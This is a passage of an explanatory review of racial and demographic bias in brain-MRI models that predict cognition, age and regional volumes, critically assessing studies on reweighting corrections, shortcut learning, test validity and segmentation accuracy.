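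Image processing could add to the problem. Researchers align every brain to a standard template and divide it into regions using a standard atlas, and both come mainly from white participants. Sarah Genon, who led the study by Li and colleagues, told The Transmitter that the field had tuned all its processing methods to mostly white populations. In China, templates built from Chinese brains have given more accurate results for Chinese participants, but Li and colleagues knew of no equivalent for people of African descent. They proposed mapping each person's brain regions individually. Han and colleagues made such maps and found that the location of regions differs between the groups, but they used the maps to predict race, not test scores. Whether individual maps would shrink the performance gap is still unknown.

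Direct evidence that the look of a scan can produce a racial gap comes from models that predict age. In *Improving racial fairness in brain age models using style-transfer synthesis*, Banchieri, Zemlyanker and Iglesias (2026) converted the structural scans of 683 white, 605 Black and 431 Asian people into artificial images with uniform contrast and resolution, preserving each person's anatomy. Racial disparities shrank and accuracy improved, even for models trained on a single racial group, so part of the original gap must have come from properties of the images. Functional connectivity is a different kind of data, and the same fix may not work for it.

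Predicting age also helps to check whether the tests cause the gap. Most of the behavioural tests in HCP and ABCD were validated mainly in white populations, and Jingwei Li told The Transmitter that their validity for other groups is disputed. Age does not depend on such tests, yet models that predict it can still show ethnic bias. *Derivation of machine learning brain aging biomarkers*, which used 40,414 sets of functional connectivity data, found that its measure of accelerated ageing could be biased by ethnicity. *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* found small differences between ethnic groups for some publicly available models. A gap can therefore arise without faulty tests, though they may still contribute to the gap in predicting test scores.

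Matching deals with some of these differences by comparing similar people, but this limits what the result means. Because Black Americans have on average had fewer years of education, matching tends to remove the least educated Black participants and the most educated white ones, so those who remain represent neither group well. People with equal years of schooling may also have attended schools of different quality. Li and colleagues accept a deeper objection, that race is not a single trait that could change while everything else about a person stayed the same. Upbringing, neighbourhood and how others treat someone are part of the category, so matching on more of them leaves less of race to compare.

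The two ABCD studies show that this choice has practical consequences. Li and colleagues compared matched children and found that correlation was mostly higher for white children on the measures they could predict, while Fields and colleagues, who compared unmatched children, found it mostly higher for Black children. The studies also used different algorithms and handled background variables differently, so matching may not be the only reason for the opposite results. But matching could easily have this effect, because choosing Black children whose scores resemble those of white children narrows the range of the Black children's scores, which lowers correlation. The matched comparison is better for finding out why a model fails, but the unmatched comparison is closer to the errors patients would get in a clinic, which would use the model on everyone who came in.

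## Eighty MRI measures and a correction by reweighting

Li and colleagues compared accuracy for only one kind of scan. In *When Brain Models Aren't Universal* (2025), Lal Khakpoor and colleagues extended the comparison to 81 MRI measures from ABCD and found the largest gaps in structural scans. In *Supervised Domain Adaptation Mitigates Cross-Ethnicity Prediction Error in Neuroimaging-Based Cognitive Prediction* (2026), Lal Khakpoor, van der Vliet and colleagues tried to shrink the gap without recruiting new participants. They trained models only on white children, then adjusted them with data from 10 to 100 Black children. The adjusted models made smaller errors for Black children on most measures, but showed little or no improvement on functional connectivity. The study does not report the adjusted models' errors for white children, so whether the gap closed is unknown.

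### Changing the mix of children

An MRI measure in these studies is a set of numbers describing one aspect of the brain, such as the volume of each region. In the 2025 study, the team used each measure separately to predict cognitive ability and compared four ways of choosing the training sample. Models trained on one group predicted best for that group. When the team sampled children without regard to race, as is usual, the models predicted better for white children, probably because ABCD is mostly white. Training on equal numbers of Black and white children narrowed the gap without lowering accuracy. Raising the share of Black children beyond half brought diminishing returns.

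Lal Khakpoor and colleagues report that, even with equal numbers of participants from the two groups, the gap remained significant for the measures with the most bias, such as structural MRI. They conclude that the number of participants is not the only problem, and that brain measures relate to cognition differently in the two groups.

The two-slope example gives a reason to doubt the second half of that conclusion, because balancing the data closed the gap there even though the slopes differed. A gap that remains after balancing points more towards noisier scans or a wider spread of scores among Black children than towards different slopes. But the example has one input with the same spread in both groups, and a model with hundreds of inputs could behave differently.

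The 2025 study also tried stacking, which combines the predictions from several MRI measures into one. Stacking made predictions more accurate but not fairer. However, measures with stronger links to cognition tended to have smaller gaps. A more informative measure may therefore improve fairness, but adding more measures to a model does not guarantee it.

### Which scans have the largest gaps

The 2026 study ranked 80 MRI measures by the size of their gap. Every model predicted the same outcome, a total cognition score that combines seven tests of vocabulary, reading, memory, attention, flexibility and speed. The team trained each model on white children only, then compared its mean absolute error (MAE) for Black and white children it had not seen:

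$$\text{gap} = \left|\frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{Black}} - \text{MAE}_{\text{white}}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{white}}}\right|$$

A gap of 0.25 means the two errors differ by a quarter of the white children's error. The absolute value hides which group has the larger error, so one of eLife's reviewers asked for the signed difference as well.

| Kind of scan | MRI measures | What they record | Gap | Benefit from adjustment |
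|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional connectivity | 9 | Links between regions at rest and during tasks | Smallest | None or slight |
| Task activation | 56 | Changes in activity during three tasks | Mostly intermediate | Modest |
| Structural | 15 | Size, shape and signal of brain regions | Among the largest | Largest |
| Diffusion | 1 | Direction of water movement along 23 nerve tracts | Among the largest | Large |

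(These categories add up to 81, one more than the total the paper gives.)

Because the outcome was the same throughout, neither a fault in the tests nor the wider spread of cognition scores that Fields and colleagues found among Black children can explain why structural scans did worse than connectivity. The explanation has to involve the scans, how researchers processed and modelled them, or which children had usable ones. Differences in which children were included could matter, since sample sizes ranged from about 4,000 to 11,177 depending on the measure.

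Some evidence suggests that data processing affects the size of the gap. The 56 task measures came from the same three tasks, but the gap was smaller for those that used the Glasser atlas, a newer map of 360 cortical regions, than for those that used the older Destrieux atlas. The two sets also went through different software, so the atlas may not be the cause.

One of eLife's reviewers suggested that poor data quality explains the large gaps in structural scans. The adjustment changed the models most in the frontal and occipital poles (the front and back tips of the brain) and in deep brain structures. Measurements of the deep structures are often noisy, and the poles are probably the areas that distort most when software aligns a brain to a standard template. This explanation fits Banchieri and colleagues' finding that changing the look of structural scans reduced racial gaps in predicting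 age. It remains a hypothesis because the 2026 study did not compare scan quality between the groups.

### How the four corrections work

All four corrections are forms of supervised domain adaptation. Domain adaptation is meant to make a model trained on one population, the source, work for another, the target. It is supervised when it uses data from people in the target population whose true scores are known. Brain researchers had mostly used such methods to correct for differences between scanners and hospitals. Here the source was white children and the target was Black children.

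The underlying model was partial least squares, which condenses many overlapping brain measurements into at most 30 components chosen to predict the score, then fits a linear equation to them. As a baseline, the team added the Black children's data to the white children's training data and refitted the model.

Balanced weighting changes how much each child counts in the fit. According to the documentation for ADAPT, the software library that the team used, it minimises

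$$(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{white}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{Black}}$$

where each $L$ is the model's error on one group's training data. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the two groups have equal influence, and at $\gamma = 1$ the model ignores the white children. The team set $\gamma$ to 0.8 after a search over possible values. Suppose there are 2,000 white children and 10 Black children, and each $L$ is a group average. Each Black child then counts 800 times as much as each white child. Survey weights are different, because they aim to make a sample match its population, while this weight goes far beyond the Black share of the population.

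Lal Khakpoor and colleagues write that balanced weighting gives more emphasis to white participants who are more representative of the target group. But the formula treats all white children alike, so it does not do this.

Two-stage TrAdaBoost can give different white children different weights. It trains a series of models and revises the weights after each one. If the current model predicts a white child's score badly, that child counts for less in the next model, while a Black child whose score is predicted badly counts for more. The method assumes that a badly predicted white child's brain and score are related in a way that does not fit the target group. This is sometimes wrong, since a score can also be hard to predict because it is noisy. ADAPT revises the two sets of weights separately, first adjusting the Black children's weights while holding the white children's fixed. The team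 used 10 rounds in the first stage and 20 in the second.

The method that ADAPT calls PRED trains a model on white children, uses it to predict the Black children's scores, and then trains a second model on the Black children alone, with the prediction as an extra input. If the first model's predictions are roughly right but always too high, the second model only has to learn the correction. With a full connectivity matrix of 379 regions, however, the prediction is one input alongside 71,631 others, and the second model may make little use of it.

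Linear interpolation mixes a model trained on white children with one trained on Black children:

$$b = (1-\alpha)\,b_{\text{white}} + \alpha\,b_{\text{Black}}$$

The team used 70% of the added Black children to train the second model and the other 30% to choose the mixing proportion $\alpha$. With 30 children added, 21 were used for training and nine for choosing $\alpha$. Linear interpolation and PRED both require training a model on Black children alone, and both were unstable with fewer than 30.

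### The two slopes with a weight of 0.8

In the two-slope example, where the true slopes are 1.0 for the majority and 0.4 for the minority, a weight of 0.8 on the minority gives a fitted slope of

$$b = 0.2 \times 1.0 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

The minority's excess error is $(0.4 - 0.52)^2 = 0.0144$, compared with 0.36 for a model trained only on the majority. The majority's excess error rises from 0 to $(1.0 - 0.52)^2 = 0.2304$, which is 16 times the minority's. The weight therefore reverses the performance gap in this example rather than closing it.

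These figures assume that the researchers know the minority's slope exactly. With $n$ minority participants, the variance of their estimate is about $1/n$ (the square of the standard error given earlier). The fitted line takes on $0.8^2 = 0.64$ of that variance, so the minority's expected excess error is about

$$0.0144 + \frac{0.64}{n}$$

With ten people, this is 0.078, about four fifths of which is estimation noise. The next table compares four ways of using the same participants when the majority sample has 2,000 people.

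| Training method | Minority error, 10 added | Minority error, 100 added | Majority error, 10 added | Majority error, 100 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0 | 0 |
| Minority added without extra weight | 0.356 | 0.327 | under 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Weight of 0.8 on the minority | 0.078 | 0.021 | 0.294 | 0.237 |
| Minority only | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.460 | 0.370 |

The baseline in the 2026 study was a model trained with the minority participants added but given no extra weight. It is easy to beat, because the majority outnumbers them so heavily that adding a few has almost no effect. A fairer test would include a model trained only on the same 10 to 100 Black children, which one of eLife's reviewers asked for. In this example, the minority-only model becomes better than the weighted one once there are more than 25 minority participants. With real scans it would need many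 more, because a model with hundreds or thousands of inputs takes far more people to fit, but the number is unknown without that comparison.

The example also suggests that a fixed weight is not ideal. The weight that minimises the minority's error rises from 0.78 with ten people from the minority to 0.97 with 100, because majority data becomes less useful as minority data increases.

### What the corrections achieved

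For each number of added children, the team drew ten random samples of Black children and used each sample in both the baseline and corrected models. They tested the models on other Black children. To summarise the benefit, they plotted the reduction in error against the number of children added and took the area under the curve from 30 to 100 children.

| Method | Mean cumulative gain | Standard deviation across MRI measures |
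|---|---|---|
| Balanced weighting | 11.75 | 6.04 |
| Two-stage TrAdaBoost | 10.78 | 5.36 |
| Source prediction as an added feature (PRED) | 11.10 | 6.76 |
| Linear interpolation | 10.99 | 5.99 |

These units are hard to interpret, but dividing by the span of 70 children gives an average error reduction of 0.17 for balanced weighting and 0.15 for TrAdaBoost, apparently in standard deviations of the cognition score. The best and worst methods differ by about 0.014, which is too small to matter in practice. Balanced weighting was significantly better than each of the others, but that test treated the 80 MRI measures as independent, even though they come from the same children and many summarize the same images. The best argument for balanced weighting is that it is simple and works with fewer than 30 added children.

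The kind of scan mattered much more than the method. Measures with larger gaps gained more from correction, with a correlation of 0.79 between gap and gain. One reviewer pointed out that this correlation is partly to be expected, because a measure with a large gap has more room to improve. The way the gain is calculated also inflates the correlation. The gain is the baseline's error for Black children minus the corrected model's error. The baseline barely differs from the white-only model, whose error for Black children is used to calculate the gap, so the gap and the gain contain nearly the same number.

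Balanced weighting and TrAdaBoost reduced errors with as few as ten Black children. The paper does not state by how much, but a reviewer estimated from its graphs that errors fell by 10% to 20% for some structural measures with large gaps. Results from ten children depend heavily on which ten are chosen, and ten random draws are too few to show how much the results vary. The draws also overlap, so the paper's significance tests overstate how certain the improvement is. If the team calculated the error bands as the caption describes, dividing the standard deviation by 10 instead of the square root of 10, the bands are about a third of the proper width.

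eLife published the study in September 2026 as a reviewed preprint, with three reviews but before any revision. Its editors called the work useful and the evidence incomplete. The reviewers agreed that extra weight on a few Black children can sometimes reduce errors for other Black children in ABCD, but thought that the claims about fairness went too far.

### Learning an average instead of a pattern

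One reviewer found it troubling that ten children could make any difference. Ten people are too few to show how hundreds of brain measurements relate to cognition, but enough to roughly estimate a group's average score.

A model that has learned nothing about the brain could predict the average white score for everyone. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the Black average is half a standard deviation lower, for example because of unequal schooling, the model's mean absolute error is 0.80 for white children and 0.90 for Black children. Adding ten Black children with a weight of 0.8 moves the prediction most of the way towards the Black average. The error then falls to about 0.83 for Black children and rises to about 0.88 for white children. The correction removes most of the extra error for Black children even though the model has still learned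 nothing about the brain.

The 2026 study cannot rule this out. It found a similar pattern of gains with the coefficient of determination, but that measure also improves when a model predicts a group's average more accurately. Correlation within the Black group would be more informative because it ignores errors in the group's average.

Lal Khakpoor and colleagues compared how much the weight on each brain feature changed under balanced weighting and under the baseline after adding 100 Black children. The weights changed most for the measures with large gaps and hardly at all for connectivity, where the largest change was below 0.001. This is weak evidence about the cause of the gap. Balanced weighting gives Black children more influence by design, so it will necessarily change the model more than the baseline does. A model with 71,631 connections also usually gives each one a tiny weight,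 so its changes will look small next to those of a model with a few dozen brain volumes.

It is also possible that the corrected models partly learned differences between sites and scanners rather than between children, because Black children are unevenly spread across ABCD's sites and scanners. A reviewer recommended testing the models on children from sites absent from the training data, as Li and colleagues did.

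### Why functional connectivity looks fair here

Li and colleagues found clear gaps using functional connectivity alone, while the 2026 study ranked it as the fairest kind of scan. Both findings can be true, since even the fairest of the 80 measures may still show a gap.

The choice of outcome explains some of the difference. The 2026 study predicted only total cognition, and the earlier results for that score were mixed. Li and colleagues' models favoured white children when trained only on white children, but showed no significant difference when trained only on Black children. When trained on the full dataset without adjusting for background variables such as parents' education, they predicted total cognition more accurately for Black children. The largest gaps in the earlier study may have been in scores that the 2026 study did not examine.

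The measure of error also matters. Li and colleagues' predictive COD uses squared errors, which exaggerate differences in spread. If errors follow a bell curve and their variance is 26% larger in one group, that group's mean squared error is also 26% larger, but its mean absolute error is only 12% larger.

The most important difference between the two studies could be how they matched children. Li and colleagues compared Black and white children with similar scores and backgrounds. The 2026 study drew its training and test children from two "matched groups", but race is one of the variables on which these groups match, so each group must contain a similar mix of Black and white children. This matching makes the training and test samples alike, but it does not make the Black and white children similar in background, as the term led one reviewer to assume.

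A model can look fair in an unmatched comparison and unfair in a matched one. The model in the earlier example predicts each group's true average for every member, so its average error is the same for both groups if their scores are equally spread. Its bias appears only in a comparison of children with the same score, where it predicts too low a score for the Black child and too high a score for the white child.

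A model trained only on white children cannot learn the racial difference in average scores directly, but it might learn something similar through poverty. Marek and colleagues (2026) found that socioeconomic status was more strongly associated with brain organisation in ABCD than any other variable, and that models of this association worked across different groups. If a model learns from white children that connectivity patterns linked to poverty go with lower scores, it will also predict lower scores for Black children, who are poorer on average. Its predictions could be about right for the group, making the unmatched gap small, but it would underrate a Black child who did well despite growing up poor. Li and colleagues found this kind of underprediction for total cognition, though they had removed the influence of parents' education, so poverty can explain only part of it. Neither study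 tested the idea directly.

The small gap would also explain why correction did not help with connectivity. Where the white-only model is already nearly as accurate for Black children, reweighting can remove little bias, and it adds noise by relying on a few people. For several connectivity measures, the cumulative gain was near zero or negative. The paper's abstract states that all the methods reduced errors for Black participants, which is true on average but not for every kind of scan.

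### Who would get the corrected model

Lal Khakpoor and colleagues say their primary aim is to improve accuracy for the minority group, not to equalize accuracy between groups. That is reasonable, but it means the corrected model is not meant for everyone. In the two-slope example, using the weighted line for a population that is 90% majority would raise the average excess error from 0.036 to 0.209, even if the slopes were known exactly. A clinic would need to keep the original model for white patients and use the corrected one for Black patients.

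The clinic would then have to choose a model by race. Some people belong to more than one category, and others prefer not to state theirs. eLife's reviewers questioned whether race-specific models are preferable to one model trained on a broadly representative sample, or to a model that includes the social and technical causes of the difference. A model that includes these causes could directly use family income, neighbourhood conditions or scan quality, which vary widely among Black children and among white children. One reviewer criticised the study for paying little attention to these causes and for treating the white pattern as the starting point for everyone.

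The paper's other listed limits are its single composite score, its single group of American children and its linear models, which each use one kind of scan. Its extreme imbalance was also deliberate, since ABCD has far more than 100 Black children. The imbalance makes the study a useful test for countries and communities without large studies, but nobody has yet tried these corrections on an independent dataset from one of them.

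Correction also depends on trustworthy scores for the added participants. If a test underestimates Black children's ability, a model trained with extra weight on their scores will reproduce the error more closely, and its measured accuracy will improve.

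## People whose scores defy the usual profile

A model can also fail particular people within every group, a problem that a comparison of averages for Black and white participants would miss. In *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022) found that models kept failing the same people. They concluded that the models had learned a profile that mixes the tested ability with features that usually accompany it, such as schooling and age. The models failed people who scored well without fitting the profile of a high scorer, and people who scored badly despite fitting it.

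### Sorting people into high and low scorers

The main dataset was new and covered 129 people scanned at Yale. It spanned a wide range of ages and deliberately included many participants who had a mental illness or did not identify as white. Greene and colleagues checked their results in two public datasets, one with 163 people from a UCLA study that included psychiatric patients and one with 664 healthy young adults from HCP. Each Yale participant had eight fMRI scans, two at rest and six during tasks, and took tests that gave 16 scores for abilities such as vocabulary, memory and reasoning.

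For each test, the team labelled people high scorers if they scored at least a third of a standard deviation above the norm for their age, and low scorers if they scored at least that far below it. They left out everyone in between. To classify one person, they set that person aside and drew equal numbers of high and low scorers from the rest. They picked the connections that correlated with the label, added up the positively and negatively correlated ones separately, and trained a linear classifier on the two sums. The classifier then labelled the person set aside. They repeated this 100 times with different draws, and the share of wrong labels was that person's misclassification frequency.

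The models beat chance (50% accuracy) on 14 of the 16 tests. Their accuracy averaged 68% using the best scan for each test, but only 60% across all scans.

### How consistent the errors were

For most tests, the models labelled most people correctly nearly every time and a smaller number wrongly nearly every time. When the team shuffled the labels, the models misclassified most people about half the time. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team reshuffled the labels on every repeat, so each person's errors averaged out. In the real analysis, the labels stayed fixed and the training samples overlapped, so even a model fitted to noise could repeatedly misclassify the same people.

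The errors also persisted from one scan to another for 15 of the 16 tests, so they did not depend much on what people were doing in the scanner. They varied with the ability being tested, and misclassification frequencies were more similar for tests whose scores agreed more closely (rank correlation 0.49).

The most convincing evidence that the errors were not specific to one small sample came from testing models across datasets. A model trained on Yale data did well on the UCLA participants whom UCLA's own models had classified correctly, and worse than chance on those they had misclassified. The same was true when UCLA models were tested on Yale participants, and between Yale and HCP.

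### The profile the models had learned

Greene and colleagues examined whether 15 personal characteristics were related to how often participants in the Yale data were misclassified. Five were related among both low and high scorers.

| Characteristic | Correlation, low scorers | Correlation, high scorers | People the models tended to get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.32 | −0.33 | More educated low scorers, less educated high scorers |
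| Age | −0.38 | 0.32 | Younger low scorers, older high scorers |
| Head movement | −0.40 | 0.48 | Low scorers who lay still, high scorers who moved |
| Overall cognitive ability | 0.31 | −0.45 | People whose score on a test was out of line with their general level |
| Race (compared by medians) | – | – | White low scorers, high scorers who did not identify as white |

The models had no direct information about education, age or race, so they must have relied on traces of these in the scans. Among people the models usually classified correctly, those with more education had higher average scores, with a correlation of 0.48. Among people they usually misclassified, this link was much weaker, and scores were no longer linked to age, race or movement.

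The profile depends on who is in the sample. Psychiatric symptoms and medication were related to misclassification in the UCLA sample, but symptoms were unrelated to scores in HCP, which had recruited healthy people. The models also used information beyond the profile, since in most cases their brain measure was still related to the test score after the team controlled for all the recorded characteristics.

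The row for overall cognitive ability suggests another explanation for some of the errors. Someone who usually does well may have a bad day and get a low score on one test. If the scan reflected the person's usual ability, the model would predict a high score, and the team would count this as a misclassification. Education could produce the same pattern, because a low score from a highly educated person is more likely to be a fluke. Testing people several times would help separate errors in the model from errors in the score.

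O'Neill, Pax and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting cognitive functioning in early psychosis*, repeated the analysis in 92 patients. The models misclassified 32% to 38% of them, depending on the outcome, more than half the time. They more often misclassified low scorers from better-off families and high scorers who had taken antipsychotic drugs for longer. Both links fit the idea of a profile, but the evidence is weak. The team tested eight characteristics separately in low and high scorers, so about one of the 16 results for total cognition would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Adjusting for family status lowered the correlation between predicted and actual total cognition only from 0.30 to 0.26.

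### Training a model on the misclassified

Greene and colleagues also trained models only on misclassified people, sometimes as few as 18. These models worked on the misclassified people in another dataset but did worse than chance on everyone else. The team then reversed the models by swapping the connections that counted towards a high score with those that counted against it. The reversed models' accuracy on the correctly classified people was 64% in the Yale and UCLA comparison and 76% in the Yale and HCP comparison. The team inferred that largely the same brain connections relate to scores in both groups, but in opposite ways.

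This inference is doubtful because the way the team chose the groups would produce a reversal anyway. Suppose a brain measure correctly labels 70 of 100 high scorers and 70 of 100 low scorers. The 60 misclassified people are 30 high scorers with a low brain measure and 30 low scorers with a high one. Among these 60, a high brain measure always goes with a low score, even if their scores differed from the prediction by chance. A model trained on them will learn the reversed rule, which will also work on misclassified people elsewhere as long as the original rule holds there.

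In O'Neill and colleagues' study, predictions from a model of fluid cognition (reasoning and other skills that depend little on learned knowledge) had a correlation of −0.62 with the scores of misclassified patients, and 0.62 after reversal. The reversal adds little evidence that the model learned a profile, because reversing predictions always reverses the sign of their correlation. The link between misclassification and characteristics such as education and head movement is better evidence, because the selection of the groups does not guarantee that link.

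The reversed model is also no use for prediction. A clinic would use it only for patients the ordinary model gets wrong, and it can't identify those patients without already knowing their scores.

### When the test measures more than the ability

A test score can reflect schooling, language or familiarity with the material as well as the ability the test is named after. The Boston Naming Test, one of the Yale measures, asks people to name 60 line drawings, from trees and pencils to a sphinx and scaffolding. Its designers made it for English speakers in North America, and *Culture Effects on the Chinese Version Boston Naming Test Performance* notes that familiarity with the objects differs between cultures. Someone may fail to name a sphinx because they have trouble finding words or because they have never seen one. According to *Naming ability assessment in neurocognitive disorders*, scores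 also rise with education, and the test may be unsuitable for bilingual people.

Tests that use little language can have the same problem. Symbol Search, another of the Yale measures, is a timed search for matching symbols. *Neuropsychological Test Norms for the Assessment of HIV-Associated Neurocognitive Impairment* reports that among South African adults, education alone accounted for 8.1% of the variance in Symbol Search scores, ethnicity for 7.6%, and the language of testing for only 0.6%.

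HCP and ABCD both use the NIH Toolbox, a set of short computerised tests. *Language experience influences performance on the NIH Toolbox Cognition Battery* (Chung-Fat-Yim, Hayakawa and Marian, 2025) reports results for 169 young adults. On a working memory test that requires recalling items in English, people who learned two languages early and spoke both well scored lower than people who learned their second language later and spoke it less well. The researchers suggest that the test may partly measure knowledge of English. But the groups did not differ in English vocabulary, so knowing fewer words is unlikely to be the whole reason.

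Schooling may improve the ability a test measures, so a link between schooling and scores does not prove that the test is biased. Changing the test provides better evidence. *Reducing Black–White Racial Differences on Intelligence Tests Used in Hiring* describes research in which tests that relied less on prior knowledge showed smaller racial differences. A test can be misleading about a person's level but still useful for tracking change. *Comparable performance of the NACC Uniform Data Set version 3* examined 14,389 older Americans, including 2,855 African Americans. White participants scored higher on most tests at the first visit, but the tests measured change over time comparably well in both groups.

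A model trained on biased scores can pick up signs of schooling in the scans and underrate people with little schooling who scored well. Greene and colleagues' models often underrated high scorers who did not identify as white. Similarly, Li and colleagues' models underpredicted Black children's scores on several measures.

### Why a balanced sample can leave the problem in place

If a model fails a group because its training data include too few members, adding more can help. A learned profile is a different problem because it comes from how characteristics and scores are related in the sample. Suppose a study recruits 100 people with more schooling and 100 with less, and their scans show how much schooling each person had but nothing else related to their scores.

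| Group | High scorers | Low scorers | Model's prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 70 | 30 | High for everyone | 70% |
| Less schooling | 30 | 70 | Low for everyone | 70% |

The groups are the same size and the model is equally accurate for both, so there is no representation or performance gap. But the model is wrong about every high scorer with less schooling and every low scorer with more schooling. Recruiting another 1,000 people in the same proportions would not correct these errors.

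Researchers would see the problem if they compared the share of high scorers the model finds in each schooling group, since it finds all of them in one and none in the other. But they could miss it by comparing only racial groups. If Black and white participants had the same mix of schooling and scores, the model would find 70% of the high scorers in each racial group.

Comparing average brain scans would not help either. Greene and colleagues found no consistent difference in average connectivity between people the models classified correctly and people they misclassified. This is unsurprising because the misclassified group includes both high scorers who look like low scorers and low scorers who look like high scorers, and their differences largely cancel out in the average.

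To stop the model from using schooling, the researchers would need equal numbers of high and low scorers at each level of schooling. In this example the model's accuracy would then fall to 50%, which would show that it had learned nothing else.

Marek and colleagues ran a similar test with real data. They trained models to predict ABCD children's total cognition scores, which they call IQ, from functional connectivity. Each training sample had 579 children and a similar spread of IQ, but the neighbourhoods differed between samples. They then tested the models on children from the full range of neighbourhoods.

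| Neighbourhoods in the training sample | Correlation between predicted and actual IQ |
|---|---|
| Full range | 0.30 |
| Better-off only | 0.01 |
| Poorer only | 0.30 |

In better-off neighbourhoods, socioeconomic status and IQ were almost unrelated. Even the models that worked predicted socioeconomic status better than they predicted IQ, which they had been trained on. Marek and colleagues call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on something that accompanies its target instead of the target itself. Including poorer children made the sample more representative and the predictions more accurate, but it also gave the models a shortcut.

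The shortcut is probably not the whole explanation. Mesa (2026), in *IQ’s link to brain structure, function in children may be a mirage*, reports Marek's view that accounting for socioeconomic status eliminated the link between IQ and brain organisation. But in the study itself, the adjustment lowered the correlation for connectivity models by about a third, from 0.36 to 0.23. Even that drop may overstate the shortcut's role, because if poverty affects cognition by changing the brain, the adjustment also removes part of a real relation between brain and cognition.

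### What Greene and colleagues propose

Their framework begins before data collection. Researchers should recruit more people from underrepresented groups, choose tests that are valid for the people taking them, and record more about each participant. Where possible, they should replace race with the variables it stands in for, such as quality of schooling. Even years of education is a rough measure, and *Semantic Intrusion Errors Overcome the Impact of Literacy and Educational Attainment* cites evidence that literacy predicts cognitive decline more accurately than years of education does.

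The next step is to use norms that suit the participants and to correct for characteristics that distort the scores. The usual correction estimates one relation between a characteristic, such as education, and scores, then subtracts the estimated effect from everyone's score. If the relation is stronger in one group than in another, this leaves some of the distortion and can even create a new one. Greene and colleagues therefore recommend methods that let the relation vary, such as including the product of two characteristics in the correction or splitting the sample.

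Some groups may need separate models. Greene and colleagues give the example of memory for lists of digits and words. Among native English speakers, the number of items people can remember depends on how fast they can silently repeat them, but this link is much weaker among native Mandarin speakers. A brain model of verbal memory might therefore be tracking different processes in the two groups. Unlike the reversed model, separate models for the two languages would be practical, because a clinic can ask about a patient's native language before making a prediction.

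Even with separate models, people within a group may differ too much for one model to suit them all. Mattoni, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectivity heterogeneity and consequences for clinical and cognitive prediction*, found that the average pattern of connections between brain regions in ABCD poorly reflected every individual child. They did not test whether this mismatch causes the errors that Greene and colleagues found.

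Finally, researchers should describe any profile that remains and say whom they expect the model to work for. Success in several datasets is not enough to show this. Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-phenotype predictions can survive across diverse real-world data*, report that predictions can hold up across varied samples, but Greene and colleagues' models also held up across samples and still made the same kinds of errors.

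## Tests of when an unbalanced dataset harms a model

Researchers can test whether a representation gap harms a model by training versions of it on different mixes of people and comparing how well each version works for every group. In these experiments, some models lost accuracy when their training data left a group out, while others did about as well without it. The explanation for most of these results may be that leaving people out does little harm when inputs relate to outcomes in the same way in every group, and more harm when the relation differs.

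### Outlining a small brain structure

To measure a brain region's volume, researchers have to mark its edges on a scan, which segmentation software does automatically. In *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation*, Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues (2025) tested four segmentation methods on the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in each half of the brain. They used scans of 204 HCP participants in which a neuroanatomist had outlined the structure by hand.

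The team trained four versions of each method, each on data from a single group (Black women, Black men, white women or white men). They then tested every version on 78 other people, 19 or 20 from each group.

ANTs, the one traditional method, uses atlases, which are scans an expert has labelled. It warps each atlas to fit the new brain and combines the labels by weighted vote. Each version of ANTs used ten atlases. UNesT, nnU-Net and CoTr are neural networks, and each version learned from 30 to 33 scans.

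The main measure of accuracy was the Dice coefficient, which compares the manual region $X$ with the software's region $Y$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

It is 1 when the two regions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap at all.

| Method | Average Dice, range across versions | Gain from matching race (right, left) | Extra gain when sex matched too (right, left) |
|---|---|---|---|
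| ANTs | 0.76–0.82 | 0.021, 0.022 | 0.008, 0.011 |
| UNesT | 0.80–0.83 | 0.008, 0.011 | 0.012, 0.014 |
| CoTr | 0.85–0.86 | 0.002, 0.000 | 0.004, 0.009 |
| nnU-Net | 0.85–0.87 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.006, 0.007 |

Training on people of the same race as the test subjects clearly helped ANTs and slightly helped UNesT. CoTr improved significantly only when both race and sex matched, and only on the left side. nnU-Net did not improve significantly with any kind of match, and matching sex alone made no significant difference to any method.

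These averages don't show which groups lost accuracy. With atlases from white women, ANTs had a Dice of 0.80 to 0.82 for all four groups on the right side. With atlases from Black men, it had 0.80 for Black women but only 0.74 for white women. ANTs was just as accurate for Black women with atlases from white people as with atlases from other Black women. ANTs is therefore sensitive to race, but using only atlases from white people, the more likely gap in practice, did not visibly harm Black women. Each version used only ten atlases, so the poor results with atlases from Black people could also be due to which ten people the team happened to use.

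The same atlases from Black men produced the largest error in volume. Averaged over all the test participants, ANTs estimated the left nucleus accumbens at 437 cubic millimetres, 28% below the manual figure of 607. With atlases from white men, the shortfall was 5%. Researchers study the structure's volume as a possible marker of depression, so they could mistake a software error of this size for a sign of illness. Such errors might also contribute to the larger gaps that Lal Khakpoor and colleagues found in structural scans.

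A method can also have similar Dice scores for every group and still distort a comparison between them. In the manual outlines, the structure's volume differed between Black and white participants. That difference remained significant in only one of the 32 combinations of method, training group and side of the brain, while the difference between men and women remained significant in 28. The racial difference was lost even in nnU-Net's outlines. But the paper's figure for the original difference, about 380 cubic millimetres on the right side in the test group, is hard to reconcile with a standard deviation of only 126 for the manual volumes. A difference that large between two groups of equal size would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 190.

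Danaee and colleagues also tried balanced training data. UNesT did no better when trained on a balanced sample of 30 people than on 30 white men. With a balanced sample of 120, Dice rose by about 0.01 and the differences between groups shrank on the right side. The team had no unbalanced sample of 120 for comparison, so the larger sample size may explain the improvement.

For ANTs, going from 10 balanced atlases to 40 appeared to widen the differences between groups, but a single failure could account for this. With 40 atlases, White women had a mean score of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.18, while the standard deviations in the other groups were 0.03 to 0.05. White women would have this mean and standard deviation if ANTs scored about 0.78 for 18 of the 19 women and missed the structure completely in the other.

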